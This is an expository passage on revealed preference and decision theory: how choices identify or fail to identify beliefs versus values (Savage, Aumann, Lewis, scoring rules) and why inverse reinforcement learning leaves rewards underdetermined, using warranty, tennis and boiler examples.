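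Choices based on wrong beliefs can also pass the test. If the warranty shopper who overestimates the failure rate keeps her belief, she will buy every warranty priced below what she mistakenly thinks it is worth and refuse every one priced above that, and her purchases will never contradict one another. Choi and colleagues make the general point that when an unobserved factor enters the utility function, choices still satisfy GARP if the factor stays fixed but may violate it if the factor changes. A stable misperception therefore passes the test, but a harmless change of taste between two purchases can cause a failure, as can an option that the chooser notices on one occasion and overlooks on the next.

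People may also make consistent choices by following a simple rule. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by de Clippel and colleagues in which people whose choices fitted utility maximisation often relied on rules of thumb that imitate it. A rule like "always split the points evenly" is perfectly consistent, but it may reflect extreme caution or a way to avoid thinking about the problem, and both would produce the same allocations.

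### Many utility functions fit the same choices

Another customer at the tea shop always buys the cheaper tea. When A costs $1 and B costs $2, he buys four ounces of A, and when the prices are reversed, he buys four ounces of B. He couldn't afford either bundle when he bought the other, so his choices pass the test.

The utility function a·A + B, where A and B stand for ounces of each tea, fits both purchases for any a between 0.5 and 2, so a is partially identified. If a is 1.1, he prefers four ounces of A to four ounces of B, and if a is 0.9, he prefers the B. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) gives a general version of this result. Suppose x and y are purchased bundles, and the purchases don't reveal x as preferred to y, either directly or through a chain. Then some preference that fits all the purchases ranks y strictly above x.

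The functional form is open too. A² + B² also fits, and it describes someone who would rather have a lot of one tea than some of each. The smaller of A + 2B and 2A + B fits as well, and it describes someone who values a mixture. The second person would trade four ounces of A for an ounce and a half of each tea, but the first would refuse. An assistant choosing a gift for this customer would need to know which function is right, and could find out by offering him that swap.

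All of this assumes that more is better, or at least that every bundle has a slightly better one close to it. Without that assumption, every possible data set would pass the test because, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, a person who is indifferent between all bundles could buy anything at any prices. The assumption is reasonable for money and most groceries but less safe for goods that people can have enough of, and purchases alone can't show where it fails.

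### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea of testing choices for consistency with one another "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

Choices can violate the weak axiom even when the chooser's preferences are stable. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book on games, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but chooses steak when it also offers frog's legs. He has picked each dish over the other, which violates the axiom. But a restaurant that serves frog's legs probably also has a cook who can prepare a good steak, so the longer menu gives him a reason to switch. Manners can have a similar effect. A guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two may politely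 leave the apple in a bowl that holds only one.

The customer with an efficiency index of 0.5 may be equally sensible. Each week she bought whichever tea was more expensive. If she knew nothing about either tea and took a high price as a sign of good quality that week, she was pursuing the same goal both times. The test treats "two ounces of A" as the same option in both weeks, but the change in price made it a different option to her.

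Describing the options more finely can remove the contradiction. If "steak at a good restaurant" and "steak at an unknown restaurant" are different options, the diner's choices no longer conflict. But if analysts can include any detail of the occasion, they can make every option unique, so that no two choices can conflict and everybody passes the test. Someone has to decide which differences matter to the chooser, which can't be determined from the choices alone.

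Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, answer Sen by building norms into the test. Under their condition, norm-conditional rationalisability, the analyst specifies the norm that applies to each choice and checks whether a single preference explains the choices given those norms. With a norm against taking the last apple, the guest's choices pass the test. They would still fail if he also took pears over apples from one full bowl and apples over pears from another under the same norm. I think this reply saves the test, but Sen's main point still holds, since the analyst has to get the norm from something other than the choices being tested.

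Researchers who apply the test to AI systems must also decide what to hold fixed. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applies revealed-preference analysis to a language model, which can answer in many different roles. *Revealed Rationality* proposes fixing a role within each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role. Otherwise, a model told to answer once as a cautious pensioner and once as a gambler would fail the test even though it had followed its instructions.

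Sen's objection has less force in the Dutch experiment because the designers told participants that the two accounts were equally likely to pay out. A high price therefore could not be a sign of quality, and anyone who favoured the more expensive account was getting less for the same odds. With shop data, the analyst usually doesn't know what a price or a menu conveyed to the buyer, so a failed test may reflect how the analyst described the options rather than any fault in the choices.

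## Separating beliefs from values

Abito and Salant concluded that television buyers treat a 5% chance of breakdown as if it were about 13.5%. Their calculation assumes that a dollar is worth as much to a buyer when the television breaks as when it works. If buyers instead knew the true rate but valued a dollar about three times as much after a breakdown, perhaps because repair bills tend to arrive when money is short, they would pay exactly the same for a warranty as buyers who misjudge the odds, whatever the repair costs. Varying the repair cost can distinguish wrong beliefs from ordinary risk aversion, but not from a change in the value of money when the television breaks.

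The same ambiguity arises whenever someone tries to read beliefs from bets, and it goes back to the theories that first did so.

### How Ramsey and Savage get two quantities from one set of choices

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out his method in *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926. He thought betting odds were a sound measure of belief in principle but an inexact one, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person, some people enjoy betting and others dislike it, and being offered a bet may change someone's opinion. (Morris's epigraphs to *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* include the further point that whoever takes the other side of the bet may know more.) Ramsey therefore let the prizes be outcomes of any kind and measured their values along with the beliefs.

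Suppose a woman prefers a concert ticket to lunch, and lunch to a cup of coffee.

1. Find an event that she doesn't care about in itself and thinks as likely as not. Ramsey called events of no concern in themselves "ethically neutral". A coin toss will do if she doesn't mind whether heads brings the concert and tails the coffee, or the other way round.
2. Use the coin to measure values. Set coffee at 0 and the concert at 100. If she finds lunch exactly as good as the coin toss between the two, lunch is worth 50.
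3. Use the values to measure her belief about rain. If she finds lunch exactly as good as "the concert if it rains tomorrow, coffee if it doesn't", her probability of rain, r, satisfies 100r = 50, so r is 0.5.

The third step holds only if the concert is worth 100 to her in either weather. If the concert is outdoors and worth only 60 to her in the rain, the same choice implies that 60r = 50, so her probability of rain is 83%.

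Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave the idea its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, list the parts of his theory: possible states of the world, consequences, acts that assign a consequence to each state, and a person's preferences over the acts. To find which of two events a person thinks more likely, Savage offers the same prize on either one. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if the train is late must think rain more likely. Comparing rain with finer and finer divisions of the possible states turns this ranking into a numerical probability. Once the probabilities are known, choices among gambles give the utilities, much as in Ramsey's second step.

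Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his postulates acts as if maximising expected utility. In a version with finitely many states, the person weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when

Σ p(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) u(g(s))

where p(s) is the probability of state s, and u gives the utility of each consequence. Only one p fits the preferences, and u is unique apart from its scale and zero point. The theorem idealises the data heavily. Chew, Sagi and Wang (2021), in *A Parsimonious Theory of Subjective Theory*, quote a complaint that Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes made in 1954: the measurements require an infinite number of choices, and nobody can compare an infinite list of alternatives.

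Two of Savage's postulates are meant to keep values stable across states. The third requires that if someone prefers one consequence to another outright, she also prefers it within any event that matters to her choices. The fourth requires that the size of the prize never changes which event she would rather bet on. Neither postulate requires a given consequence to have the same utility in every state. Savage's formula assumes this by making u depend only on the consequence, and p is unique only among formulas that share this assumption.

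### Two bettors who always agree

Ann thinks rain tomorrow has a 50% chance, and a dollar is worth as much to her in wet weather as in dry. Beth sells ice cream and earns little on wet days. She thinks rain has a 20% chance, and a dollar is worth four times as much to her if it rains. Setting the value of a dry-weather dollar at 1 for both gives these expected utilities:

| Bet | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
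| $10 if it rains | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.2 × 4 × 10 = 8 |
| $10 if it stays dry | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| $12 if it rains, $2 if it stays dry | 7 | 11.2 |
| $8 in either case | 8 | 12.8 |

Beth's figure is always 1.6 times Ann's, so she and Ann rank every bet on the weather in the same order. An analyst who applies Savage's formula will assign both women a 50% belief in rain, which is wrong for Beth.

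The general argument takes one line. Choose any other probabilities q that give every state some chance, and let the utility of a consequence in state s be u multiplied by p(s)/q(s). Then

q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] u(f(s)) = p(s) u(f(s))

in every state, so the expected utility of every act stays the same. Choices fix the product of probability and utility in each state, and leave open how to divide it. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, draws a striking consequence. An analyst could ascribe the same beliefs to everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates, say that all states are equally likely, and put every difference in their behaviour down to what they value.

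This problem affects inferences about values less than inferences about beliefs. Dividing the utilities in a state by a constant doesn't change how a person ranks consequences within that state or how much risk she will bear there. Bets can therefore show how cautious Beth is with money on a wet day and on a dry one, but not how much a wet-day dollar is worth to her compared with a dry-day dollar. Baccelli also points out that the method fails completely for a state in which she seems indifferent to money, since she may think the state impossible or may not care what she wins there.

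Separating beliefs from values matters for helping people who bet on the weather, but not for predicting their bets. If a reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 20%, Ann should hear about it, because she would then prefer to bet on dry weather. Beth already agrees with the forecast and bets on rain to insure her business, so talking her out of those bets would leave her worse protected.

### The letters of 1971

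The game theorist Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987), later published in an appendix to an essay by the economist Jacques Drèze. In his example, a man's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Someone offers him bets on the outcome to learn what he thinks of her chances. But money may mean much less to him if she dies.

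Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through the case for several kinds of husband. Each husband below believes the operation has a 50% chance of success and values money as usual if his wife lives.

- If she dies, the *downhearted* husband will get half as much out of each dollar. He values a bet on her survival at twice a bet of the same size on her death, so Savage's method gives her a two-thirds chance of surviving.
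- The *devastated* husband will not care about money at all if she dies. He will pay nothing for a bet on her death, and the method concludes that he is certain she will live.
- The *cautious* husband will become averse to risk if she dies, so that the utility of x dollars is then √x. Offer him a prize either if she dies or if some event occurs that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. He chooses the 10% event when the prize is $100, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. When the prize is $9 he bets on her death, because 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × 3.

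An analyst could notice a problem with the cautious husband, whose choices violate Savage's fourth postulate, but not with the downhearted and devastated husbands, whose choices satisfy every postulate. In Baccelli's version of the example, the husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and his wife may rely on his opinion when deciding whether to have the operation. Suppose she would accept it only if her chance of survival were above 60%. If an analyst told her that the downhearted husband put it at two-thirds, she would go ahead, even though her husband believes the operation is as likely as not to kill her. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory And The Representation Of Beliefs*, also warns that ascribing to people probabilities that do not represent their beliefs can cause harm.

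Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of consequences to states. This makes it hard to solve the problem by describing the consequences more fully, as "$10 and a living wife" and "$10 and a dead wife", so that each could have a fixed utility. The husband would then need preferences about an act that delivers "$10 and a living wife" in the state where his wife dies. No one can offer him that act, and it is hard to say what preferring it would mean.

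Savage accepted that the problem was serious. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025), Savage told Aumann that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### Asking about other circumstances

One way to separate a person's probabilities from her utilities is to find out what she would choose if her probabilities were different. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds these hypothetical preferences to the data. Its axioms require a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states.

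Suppose Beth, the ice-cream seller, is asked how she would choose if rain had a 50% chance. She would value $10 if it rains as much as $40 if it stays dry, so a dollar is worth four times as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Under her actual beliefs, she values $10 if it rains as much as $10 if it stays dry. If p is her actual probability of rain, then 4p = 1 − p, so p is 20%. Ann would be indifferent between the two $10 bets in the hypothetical case too, so the estimate of her probability remains 50%.

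The answer may still depend on which hypothetical distribution the analyst picks. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* criticizes the 1983 system on this ground, arguing that the auxiliary probability is arbitrary and so the system doesn't guarantee a unique result. The paper favors an earlier set of axioms by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler that does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) develops that approach by adding a second ranking, over lotteries whose prizes combine a state with an outcome. For example, someone might compare a 30% chance of "rain and $10" with a 50% chance of "dry and $10". Provided that the two rankings agree within each state, such a comparison directly measures the value of a dollar on a wet day against its value on a dry day.

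An experimenter cannot offer rain as a prize, so these answers are about hypothetical choices. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must rely on preferences like these, which actual choices cannot reveal. That would be a concession for economists, who turned to revealed preference to avoid depending on what people say they would do.

Tsakas tries to avoid the concession by using a second uncertain event, which he calls a proxy. Suppose a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, and his wife values extra money more if he recovers. The most she would pay for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed is $10,000. If money is worth the same to her either way, she believes he has a 90% chance of recovering. If it is worth three times as much to her after a recovery, the same decision implies that she believes the chance is 75%.

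Now suppose he enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once his health is known, she has no reason to care which he received. We can therefore learn her beliefs about his treatment in each case by offering her some bets on it that are settled only if he recovers, and others that are settled only if he doesn't.

1. Her bets show that she would put the chance that he had the drug at 80% if he recovered, and at 40% if he stayed paralysed.
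2. These have to average out to the known 50%. If r is her overall probability of recovery, 0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5, so r is 25%.
3. The chance that he takes the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%.
4. He gets the placebo half the time, so her belief that he would recover without the drug is 0.05/0.5, or 10%.

The method replaces a doubtful assumption with milder ones. She must have no stake in the treatment apart from his health, a condition that would fail if the drug had side effects. She must also believe the 50% figure and think the placebo makes no difference. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can't test any of these conditions, and compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which also works only if outside knowledge supports it. Baccelli's point therefore survives in a weaker form, because an analyst who uses only bets as data still needs other information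 to decide which bets to trust.

A second kind of choice can also separate what people know from what they fear. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), a doctor chooses a list of treatments to keep available, then sees a test report and treats the patient. In the model, an extra treatment never hurts a doctor who doesn't fear blame, so if she prefers to exclude an experimental one, she must dread being asked afterwards why she didn't use it. But her preferences among lists don't reveal how much she dreads it, because stronger dread combined with more informative reports can produce the same preferences. The model assumes that fear of blame affects only her choice of list, so her later treatment decisions reveal how informative her reports are. Together, the two kinds of choice reveal how much she dreads the question. The model does assume that a given outcome has the same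 utility in every state.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, took a different route in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), using a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Jeffrey dropped the division into states and consequences. In his theory people have preferences among propositions, such as "it rains" or "it rains and I have $10", and each proposition has both a probability and a desirability. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of theirs, weighted by probability:

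des(A or B) = [P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The theory doesn't require a dollar to be worth the same whatever the weather, because "rain and $10" and "dry and $10" are different propositions. It also doesn't require anyone to rank impossible acts. The drawback is a weaker uniqueness result.

Suppose a man gives rain a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of −1, and dry weather a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 1. The proposition "it rains or it doesn't" then has a desirability of 0. We can multiply each proposition's probability by 1 plus half its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same amount. Rain then has a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −2, and dry weather has a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of about 0.67. The average is still 0, and he still prefers dry weather to rain. The same change preserves his whole preference order, as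 long as every proposition in it originally had a desirability above −2. His preferences therefore don't determine whether he thinks rain is as likely as dry weather.

Preferences still determine some facts about belief. When two propositions are equally desirable, their probabilities change by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays fixed. If two such propositions, A and B, can't both be true, an analyst can also test whether they are equally probable by using a third proposition, C, that excludes both and is better or worse than they are. If the man is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", he must consider A and B equally probable. The probabilities become unique only if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, and it is doubtful that anyone's preferences show that. James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) takes a more direct approach and supplements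 preferences with people's judgements about which of two propositions is more likely.

### Charity

David Lewis posed the problem in its most general form in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He asked what determines the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl, and the meanings of his words, given every physical fact about him, including his movements, the sounds he makes and his history since birth. Lewis answered with a set of constraints that a good interpretation must satisfy together. One of them, the rationalisation principle, requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Savage's theorem is a precise version of this requirement, and it leaves Ann and Beth indistinguishable.

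Lewis's principle of charity helps to distinguish them. Under this principle, an interpreter ascribes to a person the beliefs and desires that the interpreter thinks the person ought to have, given the life they have led. If Beth has read the forecast, it is more charitable to assume she believes there is a 20% chance of rain. Because she runs an ice-cream stall, it is also reasonable for her to value money more when it rains. Ann has a salary and hasn't seen a forecast, so it is more reasonable to assume that she thinks the chance of rain is 50% and values money the same in any weather.

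In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson used charity to solve a similar problem about language. Whether someone accepts a sentence depends on both what she believes and what the sentence means, much as whether she accepts a bet depends on her beliefs and values. Davidson proposed to hold belief steady by assuming that speakers are mostly right. If a German speaker accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and rejects it otherwise, the interpreter assumes that she believes it is raining when she accepts the sentence, and concludes that this is what the sentence means. Lewis objected to maximising true beliefs, because a man whose evidence has misled him ought to have false beliefs, and a charitable interpreter should ascribe them to him.

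The difference affects the warranty case. An interpreter who gives television buyers as many true beliefs as possible will assume they believe the correct figure of 5%, and will then have to suppose that they dread breakdowns or badly need money after one. Under Lewis's version, the interpreter considers what the buyers have seen and heard, and a salesperson who keeps mentioning breakdowns could well have given them an inflated idea of the risk. But the interpreter also needs a view of how closely people's beliefs follow their evidence and of which desires are reasonable. Choices can't supply either view, so charity is a normative assumption in this report's terms.

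Lewis did not think that belief and desire would remain radically ambiguous. If two very different interpretations satisfied all the known constraints perfectly, he would have concluded that some constraint was missing.

### Do the numbers describe anything in the mind?

Lyle Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000), questioned the step from "she acts as if she had these probabilities" to "she has them". If p is the probability function derived from Ann's preferences by Savage's theorem, then b = 9p + 1 is another measure of belief, running from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. If Ann's p for rain is 0.5, her b is 5.5 for rain and 5.5 for dry weather. These add up to 11, but her b for the certainty that one or the other happens is 10, so b breaks the laws of probability. Yet a decision rule that first subtracts 1 from b yields exactly the same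 choices as maximizing expected utility with p. Ann's preferences therefore can't show that her real degrees of belief follow p rather than b.

The example refutes the claim that the theorem proves that rational people have probabilistic beliefs. It is a weaker objection to an analyst who picks p for convenience and says so, because on its own it may look like a change of units, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The difference between Ann and Beth is a more serious problem for that analyst, since no change of units could remove it.

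In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued that representation theorems can neither establish what degrees of belief and utilities are nor justify maximising expected utility. Real people violate the axioms, so strictly speaking the theorems don't apply to them. Even when someone's choices satisfy the axioms, a number derived from her preferences alone need not correspond to the psychological state that also responds to evidence, guides her reasoning and shows up in what she sincerely says.

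A defender of Lewis can accept most of this. If belief is whatever plays all of those roles, then preferences are one kind of evidence about it, and the obvious response is to collect the other kinds too.

### Measuring beliefs directly

The same choice can often be explained by different combinations of beliefs and preferences. Economists had usually dealt with this ambiguity by assuming what people expect, often that their expectations are correct, and then inferring preferences from their choices. If the assumption is false, the inferred preferences will reflect the error. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski urged economists to use surveys to ask people what probabilities they assign to outcomes. He reviewed a decade of work that had found people willing and generally able to answer.

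A choice can reveal more about a person's values if she also states the probabilities she assigns to the outcomes. Suppose a woman pays $40 more for one contraceptive than for another. If she thinks the more expensive one makes pregnancy four percentage points less likely, avoiding a pregnancy is worth at least $1,000 to her. If she thinks the difference is one point, it is worth at least $4,000. Adeline Delavande used real data of this kind in 2008. As Tsakas describes it, her approach combines women's own estimates of their chances of becoming pregnant with their choices of birth control. This identifies how they value the outcomes and helps predict how they would respond to new policies.

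Asking people what they believe has its own problems. Manski noted that people tend to round their answers, and that "50%" sometimes means only that they have no idea. Researchers often pay for accuracy to encourage careful answers, but payment can bring back the ambiguity between beliefs and values. A common scheme, the quadratic scoring rule, pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Tsakas shows that even someone who is indifferent to risk will misreport under this rule if money is worth more to her in one state than in another. Beth, who believes in a 20% chance of rain, would maximise her expected utility by reporting 50%. An unpaid question removes this incentive to misreport, but gives her little reason to think hard about her answer.

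In the warranty survey, which asked unpaid questions, people guessed a breakdown rate far above the true figure of about 5%, and those told the true rate offered much less for a warranty. Neither result would be expected if television buyers knew the true rate and simply needed money more when a set failed. The survey is therefore good evidence that beliefs explain much of the demand. Abito and Salant could not have obtained this evidence from sales records, however many they collected. Ratings from people with false beliefs about what they are judging need the same kind of check.

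### Known pay-offs in professional tennis

Researchers can study choices whose outcomes have a known value instead of measuring beliefs. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025), by Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong, does this with serves by leading professionals. The data come from the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers record matches point by point, including whether each serve went to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The server presumably wants to win the game, and the rules determine how each point contributes to that.

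The value of a point does depend on the state here, but anyone can calculate how. Suppose a server wins each point independently with probability 60%. At deuce, when the scores are level late in a game, his chance of taking the game is about 88% if he wins the next point and 42% if he loses it. At 40–0, the chances are 100% and about 95%. A point at deuce is therefore worth about nine times as much, and the analyst doesn't have to infer that ratio from the server's behavior.

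A server who always aimed at the same spot would be easy to read, so good players mix their directions unpredictably. According to game theory, in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, every serve strategy the server might use gives him the same chance of winning the game. Otherwise he would do better to use the stronger one more often. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Mark Walker and John Wooders found that win rates on serves to the left and right were close to equal in a small set of top matches, as the theory predicts.

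Anderson and colleagues tested the prediction for whole service games and rejected it. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the game, to calculate each server's best serve at every score. For most of the elite servers, the calculated strategy gave a significantly higher chance of winning than the mix of serves they used.

These players are highly practised and have a lot of money at stake, so the result is strong evidence against assuming that experts choose optimally. The calculation holds the receivers' behaviour fixed, and a server who switched to the better strategy might lose some of the gain as opponents adjusted. In equilibrium, however, switching would gain nothing even before they adjusted. A server may also want things the model omits, such as saving his shoulder for the fifth set.

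If the server only wants to win, the shortfall must come from his beliefs or his planning. He may misjudge how often each serve wins, or how a serve to one side now affects the receiver's guess later. Or he may judge both correctly but fail to work out the best sequence of serves, which the researchers needed a computer to find. Asking servers to estimate their own win rates in each direction would help distinguish these explanations.

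## Inferring rewards from sequences of decisions

Anderson and colleagues could look for flaws in tennis players' planning because they knew the reward from the rules of tennis. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, and in its economic counterpart, dynamic discrete choice, have to infer the reward. Both fields have found that many rewards explain the same behaviour, even if the agent plans perfectly and the observer has unlimited data. The observer sees which action a person takes, but not whether she takes it because she likes it or because of where it leads.

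### Two boiler owners

A woman decides each year whether to have her boiler serviced. If she does, it will be sound next year, and if she doesn't, it will be worn. The service costs $70, and a worn boiler burns $200 more fuel a year. She counts a dollar next year as 90 cents today, so her discount factor, β, is 0.9. A service therefore saves her $180 in today's money and leaves her $110 better off than skipping it. Under noisy rationality with σ at $50, she has the boiler serviced in 90% of years, whether it is sound or worn.

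Her neighbour has the same kind of boiler and never looks at his fuel bill. But he enjoys the engineer's visit, which is worth $110 to him after he has paid for it. He also has his boiler serviced in 90% of years, and so does anyone for whom

0.9d − c = 110

where c is the net cost of a service and d is the yearly cost of a worn boiler. For the neighbour, c is −110 and d is zero. No record of services, however long, can show an observer which of these people she is watching.

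### More unknowns than data

If the woman never slipped and had her boiler serviced every year, an observer would learn even less, only that 0.9d is at least c. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the current state, the agent collects it whatever she does, so her actions differ in value only through the states they lead to. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives from their paper that the policy is then optimal exactly when each chosen action leads to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those from any other action.

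A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule that favours the candidate reward which most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. The rule selects one reward, but the observed behaviour doesn't support it over the other candidates.

Noise helps because the frequency of each action shows how much better it is than the others, not just which action is best. But counting the unknowns shows that noise doesn't help enough. Here |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions.

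- The discount factor is one number.
- The rewards are |S||A| numbers, one for each action in each state.
- The agent's beliefs about transitions are |S||A|(|S| − 1) numbers, since the probabilities of the next states must add up to one.

The total is 1 + |S|²|A|. A policy contains only |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, because the choice probabilities in each state also add up to one. With ten states and two actions, an observer has 10 numbers from which to work out 201. (Rawat and Rust print a slightly higher count, which leaves the conclusion unchanged.)

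Economists reached the same result separately. John Rust, whose 1987 study of bus-engine replacement shaped the field, showed in 1994 that a broad class of changes to the rewards leaves behaviour unchanged. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, then determined exactly how far dynamic discrete decision models fall short of identification. They treated the Bellman equations, which relate each state's value to the values of the states that may follow it, as conditions the data must satisfy.

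### The family of equivalent rewards

Suppose an analyst knows the discount factor, the noise level σ and the transition probabilities, and needs only the rewards. A short derivation gives every reward function that fits the agent's choices. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, and let V(s) be the value of state s, which under noisy rationality equals σ ln Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ).

1. The choice formula rearranges to Q(s, a) = σ ln π(a|s) + V(s).
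2. By definition, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s')], where s' is the next state and E takes the average over the possible next states.
3. Therefore r(s, a) = σ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s')].

The policy determines the first term on the right but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function of the state. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward, which produces the observed policy, so one number per state remains free. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 rewards to infer, and the policy leaves 10 numbers undetermined.

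Subtracting one solution from another gives the relation between any two rewards that fit:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s')] − h(s)

for some function h of the state. The added terms work like a rolling loan. In each period the agent receives an advance of βh(s') and pays back h(s). Next period's repayment exactly cancels this period's advance, so over a lifetime only the first repayment, h(s₀), is left. The agent owes that amount whatever she does, so it can't affect her choices. Computer scientists call this *reward shaping*, after a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell on changes to a reward that never change the best policy.

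In the boiler example, let h be zero for a sound boiler and −$200 for a worn one. The shaped reward is then −$70 for a service and −$180 for skipping it, in either state. This reward describes someone who doesn't mind a worn boiler but finds the act of skipping a service as bad as losing $180. Adding $180 to every reward changes no choice and produces the neighbour's reward of $110 for a service and nothing for skipping it.

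These rewards agree only while the transitions stay the same. The $180 charge for skipping was the discounted cost of the wear it caused. Suppose a free upgrade keeps every boiler sound whether or not its owner has it serviced. The woman now gets nothing for her $70, so her servicing rate falls to 20%. The shaped reward still includes the $180 charge, so it predicts 90%.

Cao and colleagues point out that the 1999 result of Ng, Harada and Russell is slightly different, because it lets the added reward depend on the state the agent actually reaches. That reward changes with the transitions, so the additions cancel in every environment with the same discount factor. They can fail to cancel in a new environment if the analyst averages them over the old transitions and attaches the result to the action.

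### A perfect fit that predicts nothing new

One member of the family has V equal to zero in every state, so its reward is σ ln π(a|s). With σ at 1 and choice rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the two rewards are −0.105 and −2.303. Exponentiating them gives back 0.9 and 0.1, so the fit is perfect.

The two exponentials add up to one, and the logarithm of one is zero, so every state has a value of zero. An agent with this reward is therefore indifferent to which state comes next, and the predicted rates remain 0.9 and 0.1 however the consequences of the actions change. In the boiler example, with σ at $50, the rewards are about −$5 and −$115. The gap is again $110, and the predicted rate after the upgrade is again 90%.

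An analyst who reports such a reward only restates the observed frequencies. The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic warning about this in 1976, when he argued that people's decision rules change when the government changes its policy, so a pattern estimated under the old policy may not last under the new one. Cao and colleagues argue that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly treat the agent as short-sighted in this way.

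### Assumptions that narrow the family

Most researchers begin by fixing the discount factor and assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about transitions match the true probabilities. Researchers can then estimate those probabilities from data. In the ten-state example, these two steps remove 181 of the 201 unknowns.

Assuming correct beliefs leads to errors about rewards when the beliefs are wrong, as the television buyers' were. Suppose a worn boiler costs another owner $400 a year, but he wrongly thinks an unserviced boiler has only a 50% chance of becoming worn. He expects skipping to cost him $180 in today's money, just as the woman does, so he also has his boiler serviced in 90% of years. An analyst who knows the price of a service and assumes correct beliefs will conclude that a worn boiler costs him $200 a year, half the true figure.

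With beliefs and the discount factor fixed, the analyst still needs one more fact for each state. A common choice is to assume a known reward for one "anchor" action in every state. The policy then determines all the other rewards, as Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993:

1. Use the anchor's reward and its observed frequency to solve for the value of every state. There is one linear equation per state.
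2. Use the relative frequencies of the other actions to find their Q values.
3. Subtract the discounted value of the next state from each Q value to leave the reward.

When the boiler is worn, the owner's true reward for doing nothing is −$200. An analyst might naturally set it to zero instead, as in Lewbel's example of "none of these". The three steps then give a service a reward of +$110, so the woman appears to enjoy the engineer's visits, and the analyst predicts that she will keep booking them after the upgrade. The analyst can't detect the mistake from her record, because the wrong anchor fits it as well as the right one does.

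Some settings offer a more credible anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of readers of serialised fiction, who can give up a story at any episode. Lee and colleagues set the reward for leaving at zero. That seems reasonable for a reader who has lost interest, but less so for one who stops at a cliffhanger because they have run out of money.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that an anchor is one case of a broader rule. It is enough to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy. If a survey recorded how satisfied people were after following that policy, its averages could take the place of a guess about a single action.

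Another approach is to assume that rewards depend only on the state, not on the action. If the actions lead to varied enough states, one agent's policy can then determine the reward up to a constant. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 demonstration in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. A standard imitation method failed completely. Fu and colleagues' method, which estimates the reward and the shaping term separately, recovered a reward from which the ant could learn to crawl. They proved that it works when rewards depend only on the state and transitions involve no chance, conditions that seldom hold in economics. In the boiler example, assuming a state-only reward would mean treating servicing as free. The analyst would infer that a worn boiler costs the owner $122 a year and predict a 50% service rate after the upgrade, when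 the true rate is 20%.

### Watching the same rewards in a second environment

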